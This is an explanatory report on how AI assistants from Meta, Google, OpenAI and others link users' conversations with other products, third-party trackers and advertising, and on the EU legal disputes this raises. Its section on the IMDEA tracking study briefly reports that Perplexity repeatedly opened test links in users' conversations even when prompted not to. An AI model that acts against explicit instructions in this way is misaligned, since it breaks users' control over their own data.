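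Users can adjust their advertising preferences and feeds, but most can't opt out of the linking. They can limit it by leaving accounts out of the Accounts Center, where people connect their Meta accounts. If Nora hasn't added her WhatsApp account there, Meta won't use what she tells Meta AI on WhatsApp to personalise her Instagram feed. The Meta AI app also has an Incognito Mode, which processes chats where Meta can't access them, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). Nora would have to think of using it before she asks about her tremor.

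Meta says it doesn't show people advertisements based on conversations about seven topics: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The promise doesn't cover the posts or videos it shows them. The list could also miss a request for cutlery that is easy to grip, which may point to a health condition but looks like shopping.

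Meta's privacy policies allow much more than the hiking example suggests. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms, compared the old and new versions. In *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) found that data also flows from Meta's other products into the assistant. Meta can use conversations to develop its AI and to personalise the advertisements it places in other companies' apps through its Audience Network. It can also collect what other people tell the assistant about a user. If Nora's sister asks Meta AI how to help Nora with her tremor, Meta may learn about the tremor even if Nora has never used the assistant.

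### From Gmail to Gemini

Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data. It launched on January 14, 2026, for paying subscribers in the US, and SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026) reports that free US users got it on March 17. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes using it while queuing at a tyre shop. Gemini suggested tyres suited to the road trips in his family's photos, then found his number plate in another photo.

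The feature is off by default. Users must be over 18, have a personal account and choose which apps to connect, but a single choice can connect several products. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, connecting Google Workspace covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive and others, while connecting Search services includes Maps and Shopping. Depending on a person's settings, Google can also match their face in photos with locations and times to work out where they have been. It also draws conclusions about their friends and relatives, who may not have agreed to this.

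Google excludes no topics and warns that the data may concern race, religion or health. Gemini is meant not to make assumptions about someone's health unprompted, but it will discuss their health if asked. Gemini can also misread the data. Woodward gives the example of a parent with many photos from a golf course. Gemini might infer that the parent loves golf, when they are only there because of their son. If Nora asks about a tremor, Gemini could similarly be wrong about who has it.

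Woodward presents it as an advantage that Google already has the data, so people don't have to send it to another company. This avoids one risk, but in W3C's terms the data still moves from one context to another.

### Does Google train its models on Gmail?

Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google trains it on things like prompts and answers, after filtering or obscuring personal data. In his example, the model should learn to look up a number plate when asked, without learning the number itself.

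Google's help page makes clear that training can also use material from emails. Suppose Nora connects Gmail and asks when her next hospital appointment is:

1. Gemini finds a two-line email from the neurology clinic.
2. It produces a summary or excerpt to work from. Because the email is so short, this may be the whole email.
3. It tells her the date, time and clinic.
4. If her Keep Activity setting is on, Google can use her question, the excerpt and the answer for training, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. It may instead use a method such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

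Under Google's distinction, the thousands of emails that Gemini never needs for an answer stay out of training. But the emails people ask about are often the ones that matter most to them. Whether the clinic's email affects a model depends on how well Google removes personal details, and the help page gives no figures for this. Google also tells people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want it to use for training, which suggests that its filters don't catch everything.

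Human reviewers see some of the same material, including whole emails in some cases. Google says it first takes steps such as disconnecting the material from the person's account.

Nora can stop Google from training on her future chats by turning off Keep Activity. But Google then makes connected apps unavailable on Gemini's website and on iPhones, so she can't get personalised answers there without allowing training. The draft EU guidelines would require separate choices for personalisation and training. If she disconnects Gmail, Google can still train on what it has already saved in her Gemini activity. She has to delete that activity separately, and deleting it doesn't remove material that reviewers have already seen.

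### How connected data reached advertising

Google promised in June 2017 not to use the contents of consumer Gmail accounts to personalise advertisements. MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026) reports that Google repeated the promise in 2021 for Gmail, Photos and Drive. On October 16, 2026, Google added an exception to its privacy policy. It may now use content from these services for personalised advertising if people choose to make that content available to other Google services that support such advertising. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that this can affect advertisements in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search.

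People who never connect their apps aren't affected, and Google says it doesn't give advertisers anyone's name or email address without permission. But connecting an app now lets Google use its data for advertisements as well as recommendations. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) describes a person who lets Search read a hotel booking so that it can recommend restaurants nearby. That person may not want the booking to influence advertisements too.

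*Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) suggests that people can't refuse the advertising without giving up Personal Intelligence. Sood's instructions for disconnecting the apps from Search take five steps in Google's settings. Information that Search has already saved may remain even if the person deletes the original email.

When people connected Gmail in March 2026, Google's policy still ruled out this kind of advertising. An opt-in protects people less if the company can later add new uses for the data they agreed to share.

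### A Meta assistant with different terms

Meta made a stronger promise about advertising when it launched a second assistant, Muse, in the US in September 2026. Muse is an agent that can read email, book travel and make purchases. In one example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. People choose which apps to connect. Meta says its advertising systems don't receive people's conversations with Muse or the data Muse stores for them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse contains no advertisements and that Meta can use people's queries unless they opt out.

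Meta AI and Muse are both available in WhatsApp. If Nora asks Meta AI about walking holidays there, Meta may use her question to choose advertisements, but it has promised not to do this with questions she asks Muse.

The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that Meta could revoke this promise, and Google kept its promise about Gmail for nine years before adding an exception. Meta has also announced a confidential version of Muse for late 2026, which would encrypt a person's data and conversations with a key only that person holds, so Meta couldn't use them for advertising even if it changed its policy.

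The main terms in late 2026 are as follows:

| | Meta AI | Muse | Gemini with Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main direction | From the assistant to feeds and advertisements | From connected apps to the assistant | From Google apps to the assistant |
| Data linked | Typed and spoken conversations | Email, saved Instagram videos and other connected data | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search and other Google services |
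| Default | On | Person chooses apps | Off; person chooses apps |
| Ways to limit it | Keep accounts separate; use Incognito Mode | Restrict or disconnect apps | Disconnect apps |
| Sensitive topics | Seven not used for advertisements | None named at launch | None excluded; aims not to make unprompted assumptions |
| Advertising | Yes | Meta promises not to | Possible since October 2026, if the apps are connected to a service with personalised advertising |
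| Training | Yes | Yes, unless the person opts out | Yes, on prompts, answers, summaries and excerpts, if Keep Activity is on |

Microsoft could link data much as Google does, because it runs Copilot alongside Outlook, Windows and LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer products of their own to link. ChatGPT and Claude can remember earlier chats, but that data stays inside one product. They can also read accounts that people connect, but many of those accounts, such as Gmail, are on services run by other companies.

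### The request to stop Meta's plan

Thirty-six organisations asked the FTC on October 30, 2025, to suspend Meta's plan before it took effect. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) sets out three legal arguments.

A 2020 FTC order requires Facebook, now Meta, to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice and document its safeguards. It also forbids the company to misrepresent how far it protects users' information. This gives the FTC more power over Meta than over a developer with no such order. But a duty to assess risks isn't a ban, so Meta could document the risks, add safeguards and still link conversations with its other products.

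The organisations also called the plan deceptive. Meta launched its assistants in September 2023, and until October 2025 its later disclosures mentioned training but not advertising. People had confided in the assistant for two years without knowing their conversations would be used for advertising. The argument is weaker for conversations after December 16, because Meta had started notifying people ten weeks earlier. The organisations replied that the notice was brief and that people should have had to opt in.

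Third, they argued that the plan was unfair because it would cause substantial harm, including discrimination and loss of privacy, that people couldn't reasonably avoid. Meta could answer that people can avoid the harm by not using the assistant. In the Kochava ruling, the court accepted that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury, but that case involved selling data to others, whereas Meta would use the conversations itself.

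In their letter to FTC chairman Ferguson and the two other commissioners, the organisations asked the FTC to treat conversations as sensitive data. Companies could then use adults' conversations for advertising only with opt-in consent, and could never use minors' conversations for it. Ferguson's earlier statement on data brokers supports requiring consent, but not labelling the data as sensitive.

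When it announced the change, Meta defended it by comparing a chat about hiking to a post or a "like" about hiking, which already shaped people's feeds. It also said that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. The comparison works for hiking but is less convincing for more private subjects. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that people often tell chatbots things they would never post publicly, because talking to one feels private.

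The FTC didn't stop the plan. Nutech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2026) reports that the plan took effect on schedule, with no opt-out outside the EU, the UK and South Korea.

### What the missing countries show

Meta left those three places out of the launch, saying only that the change would cover "most regions". Google's exclusions overlap with Meta's. In August 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page listed as excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. South Korea had been on the list in April, according to *Gemini's smartest feature expands globally, but not everywhere* (2026).

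The law could plausibly explain Meta's decision, since its plan didn't ask for the consent that the DMA would generally require in the EU. But the DMA doesn't apply in the UK, Switzerland or South Korea. Those countries' own data protection laws might explain their exclusion, but Japan has such laws too, and Personal Intelligence is available there in Google Search.

The DMA's consent rule explains Google's decision less well, because people already have to turn on Personal Intelligence themselves. Google may have worried that tying the feature to training would make that consent invalid. It may also have had a competitive reason. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) notes that Gemini Spark, Google's agent, was missing from the same parts of Europe shortly before Google had to let rival assistants match it on Android. Google gave no reason for leaving out those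 parts of Europe.

Exclusions can also be temporary. Meta said it hoped to offer its change everywhere soon, and Google took South Korea off its list of exclusions within months. Muse reached the EU in December 2026, about three months after its US launch. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) gives the example of using a person's saved Instagram videos to find fashion in Milan. Linking data in this way would generally require consent under the DMA.

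Meta's exclusion of some regions kept people's conversations with Meta AI there out of its advertising, whatever the company's reason. Google's exclusion also meant that people who would have liked answers based on their own email couldn't get them. Neither exclusion shows how many people would have agreed if asked. If Meta brings its 2025 change to the EU with a valid consent screen, the share who refuse will give some idea of how many people elsewhere would have refused.

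## How are conversations linked with activity on other companies' sites?

A chatbot company can also exchange data with companies it doesn't own. Other companies' tracking code on the chatbot's website or app can send them a conversation's title or a link to it. The chatbot company can also put its own code on shops' websites to learn what people do there. In 2026, researchers found that the websites of six of nine well-known chatbots passed on material from conversations, and that OpenAI's advertising code on other companies' sites collected an identifier tied to ChatGPT accounts.

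### How a tracker gets a chat title

Trackers can get information about conversations with the methods they already use on ordinary websites. On a news site, a tracking script identifies the article someone opened by reading the page's address and title. Chatbots often give each conversation its own page and a title based on the first question. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a script that reads this title picks up a summary of what the person asked.

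Suppose Nora's chatbot has such a script on its website:

1. She creates an account, and the script sends the email address she typed into the form to the tracker.
2. She asks her question about a shaking hand and Parkinson's disease.
3. The chatbot names the conversation "Hand tremor and Parkinson's".
4. She clicks on something else, and the script reads the new title and sends it too.

The tracker can now connect Nora's address with her question, although it has seen neither the full question nor the answer.

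Working from the eastern US in May 2026, Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots, including 17 that specialise in health, law or education. They created accounts, asked the same few questions and accepted every cookie request. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the exact words of a prompt. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 sent titles or prompts, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 chatbots, found that 15 shared conversation links or identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies.

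### Nine chatbots tested in Spain

IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, studied fewer chatbots but also tested phone apps and different privacy choices. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the websites of nine chatbots and the Android apps of eight. They identified 44 outside organisations in the data flows. Six websites and three apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots, often together with a persistent identifier.

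*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests that researchers ran in Spain in May 2026, posing as someone with questions about a medical condition. They recorded what each website sent from Chrome and what each app sent from a test phone, and read the apps' code. They varied the cookie choice, compared guest, free and paid accounts, and tested conversations before and after sharing them.

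The chatbots differed greatly in what they disclosed. The main findings below come from Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026) and Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*.

| Chatbot | What it disclosed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, website | Conversation links and titles; on shared pages, also a screenshot and the latest prompt | Google, Meta and TikTok |
| Perplexity, website | Hashed email address | Singular, a marketing company |
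| Perplexity, Android app | Text that users typed | Wingify, a testing service |
| Claude, website | Conversation identifier | Datadog, which monitors software for faults |
| Claude, website, if the user accepts all cookies | Records of activity on the site | Eleven advertising and marketing platforms |
| Claude, Android app | Location and device identifier | Sift Science, which detects fraud |
| ChatGPT, website | Conversation identifier | Datadog |
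| Gemini and Le Chat, websites | Conversation titles | Advertising or analytics services |
| Copilot, Android app | Advertising ID | Adjust, which measures advertising |
| Meta AI, Android app | Device identifier | Meta's own servers |

Refusing cookies limited tracking more on some services than on others. On Claude's website, it stopped Meta's pixel, Datadog's monitoring and the forwarding of data to advertising platforms. But at four of the nine services, trackers continued to collect data after the researchers refused cookies, and across the study 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. Some of those third-party services have ordinary technical uses, so this figure overstates how much advertising activity continued after a refusal. Paying for an account made no clear difference.

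Grok and Claude also use a route that an ad blocker can't intercept. The browser sends data to a server that the chatbot company controls, and that server passes it on to advertising companies. Researchers can't see the second step, so LeakyLM, IMDEA's first report on four of the chatbots, relied on configuration files on Claude's website to work out which platforms would receive data from Anthropic's server. Those files configured Meta's code to leave out conversation titles but allow email addresses.

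The IMDEA study treats advertising, analytics and technical services owned by Google, Microsoft or Meta as third parties even on those companies' own chatbots, so some of the data it counts as going to third parties stayed within one company. By the usual definition, neither a title that Gemini sends to Google Analytics nor Meta's use of Meta AI conversations in its own feeds involves a third party. LeakyLM had left out Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI for this reason. Bekos and colleagues didn't count data sent to a chatbot's own company as a leak, and still found leaks at half of their 42 chatbots.

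The study's other limits could make its counts too low. The researchers analysed only one run of each configuration because their pilot runs gave consistent results, but a website can behave differently for different users. They didn't test iPhones or business accounts. One researcher decided by hand which internet addresses belonged to trackers, though using criteria that the paper describes as conservative.

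### Can the recipients read the conversations?

A link to a conversation reveals little if only the conversation's owner can open it, which LeakyLM reports was the default for ChatGPT and Claude. By default, anyone could open links to Grok conversations and to Perplexity conversations by people without an account. Sending Meta one of these links therefore gave it the means to read the whole conversation.

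ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a blog post about IMDEA's report, argued that the researchers had presented their findings too dramatically, because only the links from Grok and some Perplexity conversations could give a tracker access to the text. This is a fair objection to treating every leaked link as a leaked conversation. It doesn't apply to titles, which can reveal a health problem without anyone opening the link. LeakyLM reported that ChatGPT sent titles to Google Analytics for free users who were logged in, whatever they chose about cookies. Zahn's account of the later study names only Grok, Gemini and Le Chat as sending titles. OpenAI may have changed its website between the two rounds of tests, or the tests may have differed in some other way.

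The researchers have no evidence that trackers read conversations. They planted test links in Grok chats and recorded 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days, but these visits could have come from xAI's own software. Perplexity itself repeatedly opened test links in its users' conversations, even when prompted not to.

Sharing a conversation removes most of the protection. At all nine services, anyone with the link could open a shared conversation without logging in. Nine outside companies had code on the pages that display shared conversations, and that code could read the full text. If Nora shared her question about Parkinson's disease with her sister, some of those companies might be able to read it too.

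### How companies and regulators responded

Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on April 3, 2026, three days after it was sued alongside Meta and Google in a US class action. IMDEA's researchers think the lawsuit may have been the reason. Plaintiffs have also filed class actions against OpenAI over trackers in ChatGPT. On August 15, OpenAI added a mention of third-party trackers to its privacy policy, though the researchers don't know whether their work prompted this. The researchers told xAI about Grok's public links on April 17. By September, xAI hadn't replied and the links were still public.

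The researchers had also reported their findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the UK on April 13. Spain's authority, the AEPD, cited the work in May and asked for the subject to be raised at the EDPB's June meeting. In late September, del Castillo (2026) reported in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* that European authorities were analysing the findings.

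The study points to a likely dispute over consent, though it doesn't conclude that any company broke the law. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a website places a tracking pixel or reads a persistent identifier. In the EDPB's view, this requirement also applies when a script in the browser sends the data through the website's own server, so a chatbot company couldn't avoid it by forwarding the data itself.

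### What OpenAI's pixel sends back

OpenAI has been showing advertisements to ChatGPT users in the US since February 2026. It offers advertisers a measurement pixel to put on their own websites so that they can see whether an advertisement led to a purchase. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how it connects the two. If Nora clicks on the shop's advertisement in ChatGPT, the process works like this:

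1. OpenAI adds a code called oppref to the address of the shop's page.
2. The pixel on that page saves the code in a cookie belonging to the shop's website.
3. Nora buys the weighted cutlery, and the pixel reports the order to OpenAI with the code attached. The report can include the product's name, the quantity and the price.
4. OpenAI matches the code to her click and counts the sale towards the shop's campaign.

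If the code is missing, OpenAI can try to match a hashed email address or other contact details that the shop has sent. It can also estimate some sales from patterns in the rest of the data. Shops can report orders from their own servers too, which OpenAI describes as more reliable than the pixel alone.

Besides sales, the pixel can report events such as page views, items added to a basket, registrations, new subscriptions and appointments, and OpenAI's documentation gives shops ready-made code for doing so. The pixel treats consent to send these events as given unless the shop turns consent off or the pixel finds a stored refusal. OpenAI makes advertisers responsible for informing visitors and getting consent where the law requires it.

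Advertisers see totals, not Nora's individual activity or conversations. OpenAI receives the individual events and uses them to count sales. Its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* explains that better data about purchases and sign-ups also helps the company choose more relevant advertisements.

### An identifier that returns from other sites

The oppref code concerns a click on a particular advertisement. In September 2026, Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, described a second identifier that doesn't depend on a click. It is a cookie called __obi, and on an Android phone it works as follows:

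1. Nora opens ChatGPT in Chrome. Her browser creates a random identifier and asks OpenAI's server for a token, a signed message that ties the identifier to her account. The token expires after 60 seconds.
2. The browser sends the token to OpenAI's advertising system, which saves the identifier in the __obi cookie. This lasts for a year, and its settings let the browser send it to OpenAI from other companies' websites.
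3. Nora visits the shop, perhaps weeks later and without having seen its advertisement. The shop's page tells her browser to fetch the pixel's code from OpenAI.
4. The browser attaches __obi to that request, before any of the pixel's code has run.

The order of the last two steps matters because the browser sends OpenAI the identifier before the pixel can use a mode that is meant to send events without cookies.

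Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and also examined several months of traffic involving 936 advertisers' pixels. On the phone, 12 commercial websites sent OpenAI the same __obi value. In the wider traffic, 12 of 30 values appeared with more than one advertiser, and one appeared with ten. The cookie also works for people who aren't logged in to ChatGPT. Of 932 tokens, 196 were tied to an anonymous identifier instead of an account, and that identifier stayed the same on a device for at least 27 days.

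The pixel can also collect contact details that the shop hasn't chosen to send, by searching forms, the text of the page and the data that the shop's other tracking tools use. Buchodi saw 685 events with details the pixel had collected automatically and 255 with details the advertiser had supplied. The pixel hashes names, email addresses and phone numbers, but sends cities and postcodes unhashed. OpenAI tells shops in its documentation not to send phone numbers, even hashed ones, yet the pixel was collecting them automatically. Advertisers control whether this automatic matching is on, and it was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could determine.

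OpenAI's pixel skips fields for passwords, card numbers, medical history and diagnoses, and it removes the part of a web address that often contains search terms. But it sends the rest of the address, and some of the addresses Buchodi saw named a medical condition or belonged to a service for people in debt. If the shop sold Nora's cutlery on a page whose address ended in "tremor-aids", the pixel would send those words too.

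### What the cookie analysis leaves open

OpenAI's server signed a token containing both the account and the identifier, so the company had the information to connect them. Buchodi then saw the same identifier arrive from shops. But nobody outside OpenAI can see whether its servers keep the connection and add the shop visits to the person's ChatGPT record. The evidence better supports Buchodi's statement that OpenAI can connect the two than the headline's claim that ChatGPT "now knows" what people do elsewhere. Studies of advertising SDKs had the same limitation.

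The cookie also reaches only some users. Buchodi observed it in Chrome on Android and didn't test Chrome on computers. Browsers on iPhones block cookies of this kind. Only about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token, so a study that analyses each configuration once, as IMDEA's did, could easily miss the cookie.

Buchodi also questioned how OpenAI asks for consent. OpenAI lists __obi in its cookie policy as an analytics cookie, a type it says helps it understand how people use its services. It asks about marketing cookies separately. Every token Buchodi decoded recorded consent to analytics, so someone who accepted analytics cookies but refused marketing cookies would apparently still get an identifier that advertisers' websites send back to OpenAI.

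Buchodi asked OpenAI about this on September 14. OpenAI Support replied that it would share the observations internally, but it didn't explain the classification or confirm what happens to people who refuse marketing.

### Does ChatGPT use past conversations to choose advertisements?

Some reports about ChatGPT's advertisements say that OpenAI uses only the current conversation, while OpenAI has also said that it may use more. Both can be right, because there are two modes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a choice that OpenAI offers before it starts personalising a person's advertisements:

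| Data used to choose advertisements | Before opting in, or after declining | After opting in |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the current conversation | Yes | Yes |
| General location and type of device | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisements the person has interacted with | No | Yes |
| Wider context from the person's conversations | No | Yes |

OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* explains that the system uses the current conversation to choose advertisements and, "depending on the country and a user's settings", may also use the person's broader ChatGPT experience to reflect their interests. The report that past chats and memories play no part describes the case where the system uses only the current conversation. In that case, if Nora asks for a mattress recommendation, she may see an advertisement for mattresses. If the system also uses her broader ChatGPT experience, an earlier conversation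 about her early shifts could influence which advertisement she sees.

OpenAI's reference to the country means that people in different countries may not get the same choice. The advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans, so people can also avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan. OpenAI says that in every mode, advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers and advertisers can't see chats or memories.

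It's less clear whether OpenAI can use purchases on other websites to personalise advertisements. Pogorelec describes the second mode as drawing on activity inside ChatGPT, which suggests it can't. But the opt-out setting in shops' reports refers to "future user-level personalization", and the setting would have little purpose if OpenAI never intended to use such events for personalisation. "Future" could mean the next advertisement a person sees or a feature OpenAI hasn't launched yet.

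### Advertisers' customer lists

Advertisers can also upload lists of their customers' contact details. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, tested this for the news site 404 Media by buying two advertisements in ChatGPT. The lists can also contain Android advertising IDs, which brokers use to organise location records. An advertiser could therefore, at least technically, use a broker's list of phones recorded at a particular place to target those phones' users in ChatGPT.

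An advertiser can add "context hints" describing the conversations where its ad would be relevant. Cox asked to reach people discussing privacy, ChatGPT or current technology. OpenAI treats the hints as guidance, not as strict rules about where an ad appears.

OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. It also said that being on a list isn't enough to make an advertisement appear, and that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users before it can target a list or bid more for the people on it. With fewer matches, the advertiser can only exclude people on the list. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes more of the reply, in which OpenAI said that advertisers can't see which individuals matched. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Cox asked whether it hashes the plain addresses it receives, as Meta does.

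The minimum prevents an advertiser from targeting Nora alone by uploading only her address. It does much less to protect people on a large list that is itself sensitive, such as a pharmacy chain's customers. Deleting the file doesn't end the link, because OpenAI has to keep some record of who matched while the campaign uses the list.

An advertiser could also learn something about a conversation without seeing it. Suppose the shop shows an advertisement only to its existing customers, with a hint about easy-to-grip cutlery, and sends anyone who clicks to a page used only for that advertisement. If Nora clicks and logs in, the shop can guess what she was asking ChatGPT about. The guess could be wrong, since OpenAI doesn't follow the hints exactly, but the shop could still add it to her customer record.

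## Does training a model on several products' data count as combining it?

Training one AI model on posts from two of a company's products combines the data in the everyday sense, but perhaps not in the DMA's sense. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne held that Meta could put public Facebook and Instagram posts in one training dataset without the consent that Article 5(2) requires for combining data. It reasoned that Meta wouldn't link a user's posts on one service to the same user's posts on the other. The court decided this in urgent proceedings, and critics think it misread the law.

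### How a trained model differs from a profile

Suppose Nora has public accounts on Facebook and Instagram. She writes on Facebook that she has started on the early shift at the bus depot, and she comments under an Instagram video that her hand has begun to shake. A joined profile puts both facts in Nora's record, where anyone with access can see them together.

Training a language model on the same posts works differently:

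1. The developer collects text from a great many people and may remove names and other identifiers.
2. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. The model predicts each token from the ones before it.
4. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely.

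Each training step replaces all the model's parameters, θ, with θ − η∇L(θ). Here L(θ) is the model's error on a batch of text, the gradient ∇L(θ) measures how that error changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. A batch can contain text from thousands of people, and each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Nora's two sentences therefore change billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and the finished model has no record for Nora.

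This difference is less clear when a model memorises a passage well enough to repeat it. *AI hot mess*, by the legal scholar Pesch, cites studies from 2021 to 2025 in which researchers extracted training data, including nearly verbatim texts and personal contact details, from models including GPT-2, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude. If the developer left Nora's name attached to both sentences and the model memorised them, it could answer a question about her with facts from both services. It could also output false claims about her, which outsiders without the training data would struggle to tell from memorised facts.

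An assistant usually remembers a particular user by saving notes about them and reading those notes before it answers, not through training. The notes are a record about one person, so a company that fills them with data from two products has built a joined profile in the ordinary sense.

A company can also join people's records before using them for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. For example, it could match each person's Facebook and Instagram activity and train a model to predict what they will buy. Even if the finished model contained no profiles, the company would have built profiles to train it.

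### The Cologne judgment

Meta announced on April 14, 2025, that on May 27 it would start training its AI on European adults' public posts, photos and comments, and on their interactions with its AI. On May 12, a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, but only against the use of public content. Its main argument was that Meta had no valid legal basis under the GDPR. Its fallback argument was that a single training dataset would combine Facebook and Instagram data, in breach of Article 5(2)(b) of the Digital Markets Act.

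The court rejected both arguments on May 23 (case 15 UKl 2/25). It held that combining means deliberately linking a user's data from one service with the same user's data from another. Meta planned to put partly de-identified and broken-up data in an unstructured dataset, which the court didn't consider combining. It gave several reasons:

- Article 5 lists specific practices and isn't a general ban on benefiting from pooled data.
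- The rule grew out of the German case against Facebook, which concerned personalisation.
- It makes sense to ask a user for consent if the company is linking that user's own data.
- The legislature doesn't appear to have had AI training in mind.

The court acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree, and that Article 5(2) is meant to stop gatekeepers from exploiting the advantages of pooled data. But it didn't think a practice falls under the rule just because it raises the same concern.

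Meta also relied in court on an excerpt from the Commission's then-confidential decision on its consent-or-pay model. In the excerpt, the Commission described combining as involving data about the same person. The law firm Freshfields argues in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) that the Commission distinguished such combinations from using de-identified data to train AI. Pesch replies that the decision, which has since been published, concerned advertising profiles and didn't explore the limits of the rule. The judges said the excerpt didn't show whether the Commission meant its description of combining as a complete definition, which fits Pesch's account better.

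The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest in developing AI as a legal basis for the training under the GDPR. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, let people object before training began, and used only public posts. The court thought users could reasonably expect this use only for posts made since June 26, 2024, when Meta had first planned to start training, but it let Meta use older posts too.

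### How far the ruling reaches

In urgent proceedings, the judges made only a summary review and accepted facts that seemed more likely than not. They could not ask the Commission for its opinion or refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. The accounting firm PwC, in *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA*, therefore treats the ruling as an indication of where the law may go rather than as settled law.

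According to two people Pesch interviewed, the judges said at the hearing that Meta's plan would clearly breach the DMA, even after they had read the excerpt. They ruled the opposite way the next day. This suggests that they found the question difficult. It doesn't show that the ruling is wrong, since judges are free to change their minds and one of the two people was on the consumer association's side.

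The ruling also covers less than an AI developer might want. The GDPR part depended heavily on the posts being public, unlike people's emails and chatbot conversations. The court didn't consider whether training breached Article 5(2)(c), the rule on cross-use, because the association hadn't relied on it.

On June 27, a month after Meta began the training, the Dutch foundation SOMI asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop it. The court dismissed the application on August 12 because SOMI had known about Meta's plans since April and had waited too long. It therefore didn't decide whether the training was lawful. Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging training already under way rather than Meta's plans for it.

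### Is the rule about profiles or pooled data?

Pesch argues that Article 5(2) is meant to stop gatekeepers from using the data they have accumulated to keep competitors out. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Meta matches Nora's two posts to each other, because a rival without a social network can't train on either of them. But Pesch concedes that probably nobody yet knows whether training on social media posts improves a model enough to affect the market.

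PPC Land overstates the conflict between the Cologne court's ruling and the Bundeskartellamt's 2019 decision against Facebook when it reports, in *AI training exemption saves Meta from DMA data combination penalties*, that the ruling directly contradicts the decision. The authority's order did keep the data from Facebook's services apart, which fits a broad concern about pooling, but it concerned data that Facebook added to people's accounts. The Cologne court agrees that adding data to accounts in this way is combining it.

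The text partly supports each side. Article 5(2)(b) says a gatekeeper may not "combine personal data from the relevant core platform service with personal data from" its other services. It doesn't say that the data must concern the same person, so the court had to read this condition into it. But a gatekeeper must also offer a less personalised alternative to people who refuse, and this requirement makes much more sense for a profile than for a model that is the same for everyone.

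The court's argument about consent is less convincing. Meta could ask Nora whether it may include her posts and leave them out if she refuses. It already does something similar for people who object, although it can still train on posts that other people write about them.

The draft EU guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR treat developing services as a purpose that needs its own consent, and training a model would naturally fall under that purpose. But a company can also develop services from joined profiles, so this classification doesn't settle whether training alone counts as combining data.

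The two readings would have these results:

| What a gatekeeper does with Nora's Facebook and Instagram posts | Cologne court's reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them to one profile | Combining | Combining |
| Saves notes from both for its assistant to consult | Combining | Combining |
| Joins them in one record, then trains a model on such records | Combining, when it joins them | Combining |
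| Puts them unlinked in a de-identified training dataset | Not combining | Combining |

The court's reading of "combining" is defensible, but cross-use may be a bigger problem for gatekeepers. If Meta trains a model on Instagram posts and runs it in a separate Meta AI app, it has arguably used one service's data in another, even if it never links anyone's records. Meta could reply that the app uses the trained model rather than the posts, or that the assistant supports Instagram and so qualifies for the exception for connected services.

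### The proposal to change the GDPR

The EU may soon make it easier to use personal data for AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88c would amend the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Member states opposed this in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EU's data protection bodies, however, had supported it on condition that it included safeguards.

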